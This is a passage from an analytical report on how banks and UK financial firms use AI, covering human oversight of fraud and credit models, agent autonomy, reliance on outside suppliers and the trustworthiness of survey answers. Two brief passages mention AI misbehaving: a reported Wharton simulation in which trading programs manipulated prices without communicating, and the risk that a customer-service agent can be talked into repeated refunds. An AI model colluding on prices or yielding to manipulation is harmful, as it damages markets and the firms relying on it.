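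Most of the banks used well-established machine learning for credit scoring and tended to run it alongside their older models, at least at first. They avoided generative AI because of the time and cost of development and doubts about its trustworthiness. None used generative AI for fraud detection either.

### Fraud detection

Fraud detection leaves less time for human review because a payment is waiting. The banks' models checked transactions in real time and raised alerts, which investigators followed up. The ECB's detailed findings describe two arrangements, one in which a person makes the final decision and another in which people step in only afterwards, for instance when a customer complains. Its summary could give the impression that investigators always decide.

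The volume of payments explains the second arrangement. Suppose a bank handles ten million card payments a day and its model flags one in a thousand. Spending ten minutes on each of those 10,000 alerts would take about 1,670 hours a day, or a full day's work for some 240 investigators. A shopper at a till won't wait ten minutes anyway, so the bank has little choice but to let the model block the payment and to investigate later, if at all.

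According to Singh and colleagues, one benefit of AI in fraud detection is that it reduces the need for manual reviews. The gain is real, since the banks also reported fewer false alarms and smaller fraud losses, but it comes partly from having people look at fewer cases.

Investigators who follow up alerts also see only what the model has flagged. They can release a payment it blocked by mistake, but nobody reviews a fraudulent payment it let through until the customer notices.

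### What banks meant by a human in the loop

The ECB asked the banks whether they had a human in the loop for each task. Nine banks' answers appear for each:

| Answer | Credit scoring | Fraud detection |
|---|---|---|
| No | 1 | 0 |
| Yes, people manually review the AI's decisions | 1 | 5 |
| Yes, the AI supports the decision but does not decide | 4 | 4 |
| Other | 3 | 0 |

Only one bank answered "no", for credit scoring. But the AI also decides in the second row, where a person checks the decision. In the third row, the person decides. Across the first two rows, the AI made the decision at five of nine banks in fraud detection and at two of nine in credit scoring. The credit scoring figure could be as high as five, depending on the three "other" answers.

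The ECB also found that banks still interpreted the phrase differently. In some cases, the human's only role was to explain a credit decision to a customer who asked.

The practical difference between these roles depends on two things: how many of the wrong decisions a person sees in time to change them, and how many of those the person actually corrects. If the model makes $E$ wrong decisions, a person sees a share $r$ of them and corrects a share $s$ of what they see, the number left is

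$$E\,(1 - r s)$$

Take an invented lender whose model gets 300 of 10,000 loan applications wrong:

| What the person does | Wrong decisions seen | Corrected | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews every application and corrects half of the errors | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| Reviews the 1,000 applications nearest the cut-off, where 40% of the errors are, and corrects half of those | 120 | 60 | 240 |
| Looks again when an applicant complains, which brings up 5% of the errors, and corrects most of those | 15 | 12 | 288 |
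| Explains the decision on request but can't change it | 15 | 0 | 300 |

All four versions of this lender could report having a human in the loop. The second makes 40% of the corrections the first makes with a tenth of the work, which supports concentrating people on the harder applications, as some of the workshop banks did.

The result in the first row also depends on the loan officer rejecting some recommendations. If the officer comes to accept every one, $s$ falls to zero and all 300 errors remain, even though a person formally decides every case.

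### Why data protection law encourages banks to describe a human role

Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

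A bank may still take such decisions if it needs them to enter into or perform a contract, if the customer has explicitly consented, or if a law allows it. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the customer ask for a person to intervene, give their own view and contest the outcome. These conditions don't apply when the bank's employees make the decision. Under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, the employee must have the authority and competence to change the result, and a token gesture doesn't count.

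In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice broadened what counts as an automated decision. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The ruling concerned the credit bureau, but it also makes it harder for any firm involved to defend itself by saying that a person formally made the decision.

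"The AI supports the decision but does not decide" is therefore the easiest of the four answers in the ECB's table for a lender to defend. The banks that gave it may well have described their process accurately, but a bank unsure how to classify a process in which staff nearly always follow the score has a legal reason to choose it.

In the weakest version of the human in the loop, staff only explain a credit decision when the customer asks. Customers can expect that explanation even after a fully automated decision, and on its own it falls short of the human intervention that Article 22 requires. If a bank offers only this, the process it describes is automated.

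UK law has since diverged from EU law on this point. According to a compliance guide by GLACIS, a new lawful basis for automated decisions took effect in the UK on 5 February 2026. UK firms answering the 2026 survey may have had less legal reason than the ECB's banks to insist on a human role.

### What UK firms let their agents do

The 2026 UK survey covered decisions that the ECB's workshops hardly touched by asking what firms used AI agents for. DIGIT reports that agents for office productivity and coding were the most common. Automated customer communications came well behind, at 16% of firms (about 17 of 105), or 34% (about 36) including deployments planned for the next 12 months. For executing trades, starting payments and approving customer outcomes, no more than 9% (nine firms) had or planned agents.

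The 9% seems to apply to each activity separately. If the same firms planned all three, there were nine firms in total. If no firm planned more than one, there were 27, about a quarter of those that answered.

About 48 of the 105 firms had an agent that could act within fixed rules, and at least 31 of those firms had no agent that wrote to customers automatically. Most of these agents presumably did internal work, such as changing code, sorting IT requests or updating records.

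Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that an FCA review of several firms found the most advanced AI models were increasing automation in cyber security, while firms still called human oversight critical. The FCA also noted that finding a weakness is of little use unless the firm can understand it and act on it. If a model finds weaknesses faster than staff can fix them, the staff become the bottleneck.

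Customer-facing agents have arrived a little more slowly than the FCA expected. In The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), the FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, said she expected early consumer applications "in earnest" at the start of 2026. By the end of July, about one firm in six had agents handling customer communications.

Other figures on customer service look much higher. In one survey, customer service ranked first among banks' uses of agents, at 63%, though Cognetryx, the technology vendor that describes the survey, doesn't give its full details. That survey would count an agent that drafts a reply for an employee or finds the right form, but such an agent might not count as automated communication in the UK.

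The same survey asked how much freedom the agents had:

| Freedom given to agents | Share |
|---|---|
| A human in every decision | 7% |
| Limited autonomy with active human oversight | 55% |
| Acting alone within set guardrails | 33% |
| High autonomy | 5% |

Judging by the first row, this appears to be the Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 93% of financial firms with agents gave them autonomy. If so, the 93% figure is misleading, because most of those firms still had people actively overseeing the agent. Only 38% of firms with agents let them act alone, or about 24% of all the financial firms surveyed. That is well below the 46% of UK firms with agents that act within fixed rules, though the UK firms may also have been watching theirs closely.

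### Payments and trades

Like the 2026 autonomy levels, the 9% ceiling leaves out ordinary fraud and credit models, so it is not a limit on all automated decisions about customers' money.

Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, describes autonomous trading and execution as limited among the firms surveyed. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article relaying a Financial Times report, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to decide trades by itself. Yet for decades trading firms have used programs that split up large orders and place them without anyone approving each one. Presumably, these firms have people choose what to buy or sell but let programs carry out the choice.

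Having a person approve each trade would not remove every risk that worries regulators. The same article describes a simulation by researchers at the Wharton School in which trading programs began manipulating prices without communicating, just by responding to one another. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports a similar concern at the Bank of England, whose Financial Policy Committee examined what happens when many agents react to the same information. A trader at one firm sees only that firm's orders, and each order could look sensible to the person approving it while the market becomes less stable.

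### Controls before and after launch

If nobody can check every decision, firms have to oversee the system that makes them. They appear to do this more thoroughly before a system goes live than afterwards.

The workshop banks had fairly extensive controls before launch. The ECB reports that they had a specific process for deploying AI models and kept an inventory of their systems. Experts reviewed model settings during development and testing, and some banks let risk staff veto a use of AI. Nine of the 13 handled AI entirely within their existing risk management function. The ECB adds that nobody has yet measured how well these arrangements work.

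None of the banks let a model keep learning after launch. A self-learning fraud model would adjust itself each time an investigator confirmed or dismissed an alert, so the model in use would soon differ from the one experts approved. The banks can still use investigators' findings to improve a model, but people decide when to retrain it and can test the new version first.

Fixing a model in place is a sensible control only when somebody monitors it, because fraudsters change their methods quickly and a fixed model goes out of date. Suppose a model catches 80% of fraud at launch and loses one percentage point a month. A bank that checks monthly and retrains after a five-point drop would act in month five. A bank that reviews its models once a year would find that the rate had fallen to 68%. A bank with no review would learn about the decline from its losses.

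Most of the workshop banks monitored their models regularly, but few had automated validation tools or explicit fallback procedures for when the AI failed. DIGIT reports that 94% of the UK firms that completed the full survey had a firmwide AI policy, set of principles or standards. Only around half reported ongoing monitoring, with similar shares for periodic system reviews and for leakage testing, which presumably checks whether a system reveals confidential data.

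Of the 105 firms, about 99 had an AI policy and roughly 53 reported monitoring, so more than 40 had rules for AI but did not report watching how it performed. Some of them may run only writing assistants, which need less monitoring than a credit model. But 80% of the 105 firms had agents, and about half had agents that act, so low-risk tools are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The FCA's supervisory work supports this reading. *Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026) lists weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring among the findings of the FCA's October 2026 paper on good and poor practice. According to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*, lawyers expect supervision and enforcement to follow, because the FCA found failings at more than 200 financial companies. That figure doesn't give a failure rate without the number of companies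 the FCA examined.

Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, now think it is more important for a firm to keep overall accountability than to have a person in the loop. This makes sense for decisions made in the thousands, such as fraud alerts. However, a manager can answer for a system only with up-to-date information on what it is doing, and about half of the UK firms did not report collecting this information continuously.

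### Where autonomy arrives first

Firms have adopted prediction models and agents in almost opposite orders. They automated decisions about customers' money early with prediction models, first for suspicious payments and then for small loans. These decisions are frequent and standardized, mistakes cost little, and a bank can state in advance exactly what the model may do. Firms first used agents for internal work, where a colleague can test a code change or correct a record before it affects a customer.

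Customer communications are the most likely next use for agents, since the share of firms using them for this would about double within a year if plans hold. The risks vary a lot by type of message. A payment reminder is close to what banks already automate, but a reply to a complaint can commit the firm to something, and the firm can't withdraw it once sent.

The workshop banks' treatment of small loans is probably the best guide to how agents will be used for payments and customer outcomes. An agent that may refund up to £50 is much easier to defend than one that chooses investments, and the bank can raise the limit later. The first agents to handle customers' money will therefore probably have low limits and deal with large numbers of minor cases, as the older models do. Caution could still delay them, because an agent, unlike a decision tree, can be persuaded, and a fraudster who learns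 which story gets a £50 refund can use it repeatedly.

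## Do firms build their AI or buy it?

A £50 limit on refunds works the same way whether a bank built its AI agent or bought it. But the supplier of a bought agent may be able to change how the agent judges claims, and the bank may know little about how it works. UK regulators track AI systems supplied by outside companies, which they call third-party implementations. These made up 17% of use cases in 2022, 33% of use cases in 2024 and 39% of systems in 2026. Among systems that firms rated as highly material, the share rose from 35% in 2024 to 53% in 2026.

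### The overall share

The rise from 17% to 33% is the less reliable step, because the 17% may be a share of firms rather than use cases, and the regulators widened their definition of AI between the two figures.

The rise from 33% to 39% is a fairer comparison, and about half of it may come from where firms use AI. In 2024 the Bank of England found that outside companies supplied 65% of use cases in human resources, 64% in risk and compliance and 56% in operations and IT. A bank and a supermarket can use much the same software to sort job applications, so one supplier can sell it to both.

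Operations and IT grew from 22% of use cases in 2024 to 31% of systems in 2026. For the overall share to be 33% in 2024, the bought share across all other areas must have been about 27%. If neither share had changed since, the 2026 total would be

$$0.31 \times 56\% + 0.69 \times 27\% \approx 36\%$$

On that assumption, three of the six points come from the growth of an area that already relied on suppliers.

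Firms also kept building their own AI. The total number of use cases grew at least 2.3-fold between the two surveys, partly because more firms answered. For every 100 use cases in 2024, 33 were bought and 67 were built in-house. For every 100 in 2024, there were at least 230 in 2026, of which about 90 were bought and 140 were built in-house. Even on this lowest estimate, the sample gained more in-house use cases than bought ones.

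### Highly material systems

Firms rated 16% of their use cases as highly material in 2024 and about 7% of their systems in 2026. Multiplying these figures by the bought share splits the important systems into two groups, each as a share of all systems:

| Share of all systems | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Highly material | 16% | 7% |
| Highly material and bought | 5.6% | 3.7% |
| Highly material and built in-house | 10.4% | 3.3% |

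Both groups became a smaller part of the total, but the in-house group shrank by about two thirds and the bought group by about a third, so the bought share passed half.

It doesn't follow that firms switched off important systems they had built, because the total grew so quickly that the number of highly material systems still rose, as Wraight reports. If the total grew by a factor of $G$, the two groups grew by

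$$\text{bought: } \frac{3.7}{5.6}\,G \qquad\qquad \text{in-house: } \frac{3.3}{10.4}\,G$$

The next table gives the number of highly material systems for every 100 systems of any kind in 2024:

| Growth in all systems | Bought | In-house | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 starting point | 5.6 | 10.4 | 16 |
| 2.3 times | 8.5 | 7.6 | 16 |
| 3.2 times | 11.9 | 10.5 | 22 |
| 4 times | 14.8 | 13.2 | 28 |

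The number of important systems that firms bought therefore rose by at least about half. The number of important in-house systems fell by about a quarter if the total grew 2.3-fold, hardly changed if it grew 3.2-fold, and rose if it grew faster.

The 3.2-fold case could have arisen even if no 2024 respondent bought or dropped an important system, because the 2026 sample had about 80 more firms using AI. If the 2024 total was near its minimum of about 800 use cases, this case would require only about 50 more important systems, all of them bought, which is fewer than one per additional firm. Many of the additional firms may have been small, with fewer people who can build a model.

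Firms rate the materiality of their own models, which can also change the figures. If a bank decides that an old marketing model it built is no longer highly material, the bought share rises even though the bank has bought nothing.

Regardless of how fast the total grew, the gap in importance between bought and in-house systems widened. In 2024, firms rated 17% of bought systems and 16% of in-house ones as highly material. In 2026, the figures were 9.5% and 5.4%, so a bought system was nearly twice as likely to be one the firm considered important. This is probably because firms built many minor tools for their own staff. In 2024, they rated 71% of use cases built on foundation models as low materiality, compared with 62% of all use cases.

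### Building on a rented model

Many of those minor tools are partly bought. Take a bank that makes an assistant to answer employees' questions about its mortgage rules. Its programmers write the screens and connect the assistant to the bank's documents. The language model that writes the answers belongs to another company, which charges for each use, and the whole thing runs on a third company's cloud, meaning rented computers. How this assistant appears in a survey depends on the question:

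| Survey | Question | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Is it a third-party implementation? | No |
| UK | Who are your main model and cloud providers? | The two outside companies |
| Luxembourg | How did you develop it? | Internally |
| Luxembourg | Is the model commercial or open-source? | Commercial |
| ECB workshops | In-house, partnership or bought? | In-house |

Luxembourg asked both kinds of question, so its answers reveal how common the mixture is. BCL and CSSF found that firms had developed 60% of their use cases internally, a category that includes work done with outside support or a university. The split differs sharply between the two main technologies:

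| Who developed it | Generative AI | Machine learning | All use cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm itself | 35% | 64% | 46% |
| The firm, with outside support or a university | 15% | 12% | 14% |
| An outside developer | 4% | 11% | 6% |
| An outside company, sold for rebranding | 9% | 3% | 6% |
| An outside company, off the shelf | 38% | 11% | 28% |

Firms classed 121 of the 245 generative use cases as developed internally and 124 as developed externally. But 75% of the 245 used only commercial models and another 11% used both commercial and open-source models, so about 211 used a commercial model. Even if all 124 external use cases used one, at least 87 of the 121 internal ones (72%) must have too.

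If those 87 count as dependent on a supplier, the outside share of all Luxembourg use cases rises from 40% to at least 62%. Only 15% of generative use cases had a model fine-tuned for the firm, meaning that it received extra training for that firm's needs. In 36%, the system looked up information in documents or other sources before answering, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Presumably, much of what firms built connected a general model to their own files.

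In the UK, according to DIGIT, generative AI made up 56% of systems in 2026 and third-party implementations 39%. Even if every third-party system was generative, at least 17% of all systems were generative ones that firms counted as their own. Few financial firms train their own large language models, so nearly all of these systems must use someone else's model.

On this wider count, at least 56% of UK systems depended on an outside company's model or product in 2026. The share in 2024 was at most 50%, which is the 33% that firms bought plus the 17% built on foundation models, assuming no overlap. The rise was probably much larger than the minimum of six points, because some products bought in 2024 surely contained foundation models. The bounds are approximate because the two surveys used different categories.

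A firm that runs an open-source model on its own machines depends on the developer for the original training, but unlike the provider of a rented model, the developer can't later change the firm's copy, raise its price or withdraw it. About 11% of Luxembourg's generative AI use cases relied only on open-source models.

"Internal" can also mean built elsewhere in the same group. Of the Luxembourg firms using or testing AI, 55% had a team of data scientists only at group level and 8% had one in Luxembourg. Parent companies in other countries probably built many of the systems that local subsidiaries called internal. A subsidiary that uses its parent's model has no outside supplier, but it may know no more about the model than if it had bought it.

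### Large firms build more

In Australia, outside developers supplied the models in 30% of use cases, according to *ASIC urges licensees to review governance frameworks*, a summary of the ASIC review by the law firm Baker McKenzie. That is close to the UK's 33%. But the website Shadow AI Watch, citing the same review, reports that 13 of the 23 firms got at least half of their models from outside, and that four firms used only outside models.

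Both figures can be right because three firms, with more than 100 use cases each, supplied nearly half of the total. If those three built most of their models, the overall share bought could be only 30% even though the typical firm bought at least half.

The UK's 39% may hide the same pattern, since ten firms held 43% of all systems in 2026. If those ten had bought only 20% of theirs, the other firms must have bought about 53%:

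$$\frac{0.39 - 0.43 \times 0.20}{0.57} \approx 0.53$$

If the ten had bought 39% like everyone else, there would be no difference. The Australian evidence makes the first case more likely, though the 20% is only an illustration.

The large euro area banks in the ECB's workshops mostly built their own AI models for credit scoring and fraud detection. All nine banks that answered for credit scoring had developed their models in-house. For fraud detection, seven of ten had done so, two had worked with a partner and one chose "other". None had simply bought a model for either task.

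The ECB attributes banks' preference for building their own credit-scoring models to their existing modelling staff, the data specific to each loan portfolio, and confidentiality. A bank that has lent to small Italian manufacturers for 30 years has records of which ones defaulted, and a supplier would need those records to build a better model. A general tool for translating emails doesn't require such records, so a bank gains little by building its own.

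Even the in-house models often used outside risk engines, data or open-source code, and the banks tended to run them on outside clouds. A cloud failure can therefore disable a fraud model that a bank built itself. When the ECB asked about dependence on external providers, three of the eight banks that answered for credit scoring had not assessed it, and neither had two of the eight that answered for fraud detection. The others had either found no material dependency or were managing the ones they had found.

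Australia's prudential supervisor, APRA, reviewed big banks, insurers and pension funds and found over-reliance on outside AI vendors, according to Insurance Journal (2026). *APRA's AI letter* (2026), a commentary by the law firm MinterEllison, notes that APRA saw the widest gap between practice and its expectations in third-party and supply-chain risk. Much of the AI is built into vendors' platforms, which in turn depend on other suppliers.

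The ECB and APRA findings are compatible because the ECB asked about two decisions that banks have modelled for decades, while APRA looked at AI across the whole firm, including software to which vendors have added AI features. Firms can't report AI they don't know they have, so the published third-party shares are probably too low. In 2024, UK firms listed embedded or "hidden" models among the risks they expected to grow most.

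### A few suppliers

The UK regulators also asked firms to name their top three providers of cloud services, models and data. In 2024, the three companies named most often in each category accounted for 73% of mentions for cloud, 44% for models and 33% for data. Two years earlier, the share was 18% for models, 25% for data and somewhat higher than 73% for cloud.

By 2026 the top three providers held 79% of reported relationships for cloud and computing power. The 2024 figure was 73%, but the survey question that year covered cloud alone, so the two are not directly comparable.

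These percentages are shares of mentions, so they don't measure spending or how many systems depend on each company. A firm that keeps backups with one provider and runs all its AI on another gives each of them one mention. The 79% figure can also understate how widely firms share suppliers. If every firm named three cloud providers, it would mean that the average firm named about 2.4 of the top three, and that between 79% and 100% of firms named at least one of them.

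The model figure changed fastest because firms were buying large general-purpose models. A bank can buy its fraud model from one specialist and its credit model from another, and many companies can make such models. Few companies can train a general-purpose model, and a single model can serve a bank's legal department, programmers and call centre. The share of mentions probably kept rising after 2024, as generative AI grew to more than half of all systems.

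UK regulators have so far dealt with concentration mainly by focusing on cloud providers. The Treasury designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties, which gives regulators direct powers over the services these companies provide to the financial sector. Wraight reports that oversight was due to begin on 13 July 2026. Google and Microsoft also sell AI models, but the Treasury had not designated any company whose main business is developing them.

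Many firms worry about this dependence. In the 2026 survey, 40% rated reliance on critical third parties as a high or severe concern now, and 63% expected it to be one within one to three years. The trade body techUK argues that financial firms can control their technology without owning it, and that control and choice matter more than ownership. That argument holds only where a firm can switch suppliers. One bank at an ECB workshop used outside models from separate providers alongside its own, so that the others could take over if one failed. A firm whose documents, contracts and staff training are all built around one supplier would find it hard to switch.

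### What firms know about the systems they buy

UK firms say they understand the AI they buy much less well than the AI they build. In 2026, 77% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the systems they had developed, but only 24% reported it for third-party systems. For those, 81% relied on vendor assurances and contracts.

The 2024 survey asked about all of a firm's AI at once. Of firms using or planning to use AI, 46% reported only partial understanding and 34% complete understanding, and the Bank of England attributed the shortfall largely to third-party models. A single answer can't be compared with two separate ones, so the surveys don't show whether understanding improved. The 77% may also overstate understanding, because a firm that built an assistant on another company's language model can know its own code thoroughly but have little idea why the model gives a particular answer.

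Banks have long used model risk management, in which specialists examine how a model works, test it on data not used to train it and monitor its results. A bank using a vendor's model may not get the training data or the design. In 2026, 54% of UK respondents found it difficult to apply model risk management principles to vendors' models, the most common governance problem in the survey, and 49% had trouble overseeing systems that third parties provided or influenced.

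In Luxembourg's reviews, banks and payment firms rated explainability, meaning that they could give reasons for what the system produced, as good or very good for 70% of their use cases in 2021–22 but only 54% in 2024. For auditability, or how well an auditor could check the system, the share fell from 81% to 55%. Across all the firms surveyed in 2024, 71% of the use cases with weaker explainability scores involved generative AI. BCL and CSSF think the systems have become more complex, though they also suspect that experience has made firms' scores more realistic.

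In their 2024 answers, respondents marked measures against biased results as "not applicable" for 40% of use cases, and 72% of those involved generative AI. BCL and CSSF suggest that firms expected the model's provider to have dealt with bias.

ASIC describes a lender that used such a system to produce a risk score for its credit decisions, so a poor score could lead to a refusal or a smaller loan. About ten months after launch, an internal report found that staff had built the model with "limited understanding" of the outside platform they used. Important documentation was missing, and nobody could explain how the variables affected an applicant's score. The lender kept using the model for several more months before moving to a simpler one.

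That model might well count as in-house under the UK's definition, since the lender developed it itself, using another company's platform. Whether the firm can find out what a system does matters more here than who supplies it.

Vendors' updates make the problem harder because an unchecked update can change a model after experts have approved it. The self-learning that the ECB's workshop banks ruled out would do the same, but with an update the supplier decides when the change happens. A fraud filter could start blocking twice as many payments overnight, and the bank might first hear of it from customers. Only 48 firms in the 2026 UK survey answered a question about how vendors' updates reach them, and about a quarter of those, some 12 firms, let the updates go straight into production. Even if the 48 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from 15% to 39%.

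### Whether buying is faster

Buying a system should get it into use sooner because the supplier has already developed it. The surveys don't give launch times for bought and in-house systems, so the evidence for this is indirect.

The best evidence comes from Luxembourg, where generative AI overtook machine learning within two years of its first commercial tools. About half of the generative AI use cases there came from outside the firm, compared with a quarter of the machine learning ones. A fund manager with 15 employees could hardly have built its own language tool in two years. Among banks and payment firms using or testing AI, the share without a data science team rose from 15% to 24% between the two reviews, which BCL and CSSF link to ready-made tools.

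A much larger share of machine learning use cases than of generative ones had reached production, which seems to contradict this, because firms mostly built their machine learning themselves. But firms had started using machine learning many years earlier, and ready-made tools are easy to try out, which adds to the number still being tested. A useful comparison would need bought and in-house systems that started at the same time and did the same job.

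Buying also adds work. In the 2026 UK survey, 40% of respondents named information security and operational resilience as a major constraint on adopting third-party AI, and 34% named limited transparency. Suppose a bank needs eight months to build a document-search tool and two to approve it. Installing a bought tool takes one month, but approval takes five because staff must also check the supplier's security, contract and data handling. Buying saves seven months of development but adds three months of approval, so the bank can use the tool four months sooner.

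The mixed approach could be even quicker. Once the bank has approved a supplier's language model for one purpose, its programmers might build a second tool on the same model in a month and get it approved in two. This would help explain why both in-house and bought systems have multiplied in the UK, and why so many of the new ones are minor.

Buying AI probably saves less time when the decisions are important. The workshop banks that avoided generative AI for credit scoring gave development time as one of their reasons. They could have rented a model quickly, but they would still have had to adapt it to their loans and check that they could trust it. Buying has most likely sped up AI use at smaller firms and in office work, but made much less difference to how soon large banks change the way they lend.

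## How far can firms' own answers be trusted?

Nearly every figure so far, from the 86% adoption rate to the 77% of UK firms claiming deep knowledge of the AI they built, is reported by the firms themselves. Someone at each firm decides whether to fill in the survey, works out what AI the firm has, and chooses how to describe it to the firm's regulator. Each step can introduce errors, and they don't all bias the results in the same direction.

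### Which firms answer

A firm that uses AI has more to report and probably replies more often. How much this matters depends on how many firms stay silent. If a share $r$ of the invited firms reply, and the adoption rate is $p$ among them and $q$ among the rest, the rate for all invited firms is

$$r\,p + (1-r)\,q$$

Nobody knows $q$, the share of non-responding firms that use AI. It could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the range of possible rates among all invited firms is as wide as the share that did not reply. In the UK's 2022 survey, 42% of firms replied, and 58% of those used AI. The rate among all invited firms was therefore between 24% and 82%. In Luxembourg, where 86% replied in 2024, the same calculation gives 24% to 38%.

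For the 2026 UK survey the range is close to useless, because the regulators encouraged all firms to answer and only 196 out of thousands did. DIGIT reports that the Bank of England and the FCA describe the results as evidence about the participating firms. The surveys are a much better guide to big banks and insurers than to UK financial firms in general, because firms that the Bank approaches reply far more often than those that the FCA approaches.

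The number of replies also shrinks as the questions get harder. In 2026, 196 firms gave basic information, 105 completed the full questionnaire, and 48 answered the question about how vendors' updates reach their systems. Some of the 57 that completed the questionnaire but skipped this question may have had no vendor systems to update, but others presumably didn't know. A firm that doesn't know is unlikely to be testing each update, so the share of firms that let updates straight into production is probably higher than the reported quarter.

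### AI that the firm doesn't know about

To answer a survey accurately, a firm needs a list of the AI it uses. Such lists tend to miss AI features that vendors add to software the firm already has, and AI tools that employees use on their own initiative.

Office for National Statistics (ONS) figures show that 35% of UK businesses with ten or more employees reported using AI in June 2026. Around the same time, 55% of employees said they used it for work or education. The gap helps to show the scale of hidden use, but part of it arises because large businesses adopt AI more often and employ more people, so a minority of businesses can employ most of the users.

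But business size can't explain the whole gap. Among businesses with 250 or more employees, 49% reported using AI, compared with 28% of those with fewer than ten. Even if every employee of every business that reported AI used it, only about half of all employees would be users, still short of 55%. Some of the other users must be students, self-employed or public-sector workers. The rest are probably using AI at businesses that report none.

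The ONS also found that larger businesses were much more likely to be unsure how extensively they used AI and how many of their staff used it. This is awkward for financial supervisors because their most important respondents are large firms.

In US surveys, 35% to 40% of workers used AI but only 5% to 7% of firms did. Hidden use turned out to explain less of this gap than it first appeared to. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes most of the gap to the narrow question that firms were asked.

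Missing tools barely affect the adoption rate of large banks, since a bank with 39 known use cases is already a user. They matter more for shares. Third-party systems made up 39% of reported UK systems in 2026. If firms overlooked a third of the systems they had bought and none of the ones they had built, the true share would be about 49%:

$$\frac{39 \div \frac{2}{3}}{39 \div \frac{2}{3} + 61} \approx 0.49$$

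The share would rise much less among highly material systems, because a bank is unlikely to omit the software that approves its mortgages. At small firms, tools missing from the answers can also change the adoption rate. In Luxembourg, at least 14% of firms let employees use public chatbots while reporting no AI of their own.

Firms can also report too much, for instance by counting relabelled workflow software as agents.

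### What a firm would like its supervisor to think

UK firms had reason in 2026 to look both modern and careful about AI. A&O Shearman reports that the government had asked the authorities for a plan to enable safe AI-driven innovation, and for yearly reports on how their supervision supports innovation and growth. The Bank of England's reply also made AI a supervisory priority for the year. Firms would therefore want to report that they use agents widely but give almost none of them broad autonomy. That is a good reason to be a little suspicious of the 80% figure for use and the 2% figure for broad autonomy.

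A survey whose answers don't go to regulators offers one test of this suspicion. In Cognetryx's breakdown, apparently of the Cloud Security Alliance survey that CIO Dive reported, about 3% of all the financial firms surveyed had highly autonomous agents, compared with 2% in the UK regulators' survey. The UK figure represents only two firms, so the comparison is rough. Still, if many firms were hiding such agents from their regulators, the gap should be larger.

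Firms also reported their own weaknesses. In the 2026 survey, many said that their monitoring was patchy, that they relied on vendors' assurances and that they had trouble checking vendors' models. A firm that cared only about reassuring its supervisor would not have reported these problems.

If firms still flatter themselves in their answers, they are likely to overstate good practice and understate weaknesses. The share of respondents that really monitor their AI is therefore probably no higher than the reported half, and the share that depend on vendors' word is probably no lower than 81%.

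The finding that 94% of firms have an AI policy is probably accurate, because few firms would invent a policy that a supervisor can ask to see. But it is not very informative, since a firm can write a policy in a week without changing how anyone works.

### Ratings that firms give themselves

Materiality is the least reliable self-rating for comparing firms, because each firm rates a system relative to its own size. A bank with 20 million customers might rate a chatbot as minor because it deals with only 200,000 of them, or 1%. A lender with 5,000 customers might give a high materiality rating to a model that scores all of them, although the bank's chatbot reaches 40 times as many people. The number of systems rated highly material is therefore a poor measure of how many customers AI affects.

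Teams that want to launch a system quickly also have a reason to argue for a lower materiality rating, because a high one usually brings more testing and paperwork. The share of highly material systems has fallen, but the many minor tools that firms have added are a likelier cause than this incentive.

Ratings of understanding have a different weakness, because a firm may not discover its ignorance until something goes wrong. The Australian lender that could not explain its own risk scores learned of the problem from an internal report about ten months after launch. If surveyed in the fifth month, it would probably have claimed a fair understanding of the model. Luxembourg's authorities suspect that firms' early scores for explainability were too high for the same reason. Early self-ratings of a new technology probably run high, which is a reason for caution about what firms now report on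 agents.

### What supervisors can check

Supervisors have advantages that polling companies lack. The FCA's rules require firms to deal with it openly and cooperatively, and a bank that answers carelessly will meet the same supervisors again within months. Regulators also know which firms replied, and can ask them for a list of their systems or visit them. They can also make the questionnaire compulsory, as Luxembourg did.

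Some checks have already found errors in firms' answers. The ECB found at its workshops that some banks had overstated the strength of their human oversight. In Luxembourg, some firms that said they were only experimenting with AI were already running live systems. In the UK's 2024 survey, firms' counts of foundation models and of transformers didn't match.

These errors look far more like misunderstandings than attempts to deceive. The UK and Luxembourg errors were found because each questionnaire asked about the same thing twice, which takes a supervisor almost no extra effort.

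In its supervisory work in the UK, the FCA reportedly found gaps in monitoring that match what firms had said about themselves in the survey. This mildly supports their answers about controls. Comparing each firm's answers with what inspectors found there would be a much stronger test.

### Why surveys of agents disagree

The widest disagreement with outside evidence is about AI agents. The UK regulators found agents deployed at 80% of the firms that answered in full. But only about 21% of firms were beyond the pilot stage in *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a global survey by CCAF, a research centre at Cambridge's business school, as summarised by Burges Salmon.

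UK firms might simply be calling things agents that aren't. Suppose the true UK share were 21%, every firm with a working agent reported it, and a share $f$ of the other firms wrongly did too. Then

$$0.21 + 0.79\,f = 0.80 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx 0.75$$

Three out of four firms without a working agent would have to claim to have one, which is hard to believe even with vendors renaming their old software as agents.

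The survey questions explain more of the difference. The 80% includes agents that only make recommendations. Burges Salmon thinks the 21% is mostly fintechs (young, technology-based financial companies), whose specialised products firms can trust with more autonomy in well-defined, repeatable tasks. The nearest UK category is constrained execution, at 46%.

Differences between the samples could explain most of the remaining gap. Counting the UK firms that skipped the full questionnaire could lower the 46% to as little as 24%. The Cambridge survey also covers poorer countries and found mature use of AI mostly in advanced economies, so a global average should be lower than a British one. The UK answers are probably also more recent, since the UK survey stayed open until the end of July and the Cambridge report came out in April.

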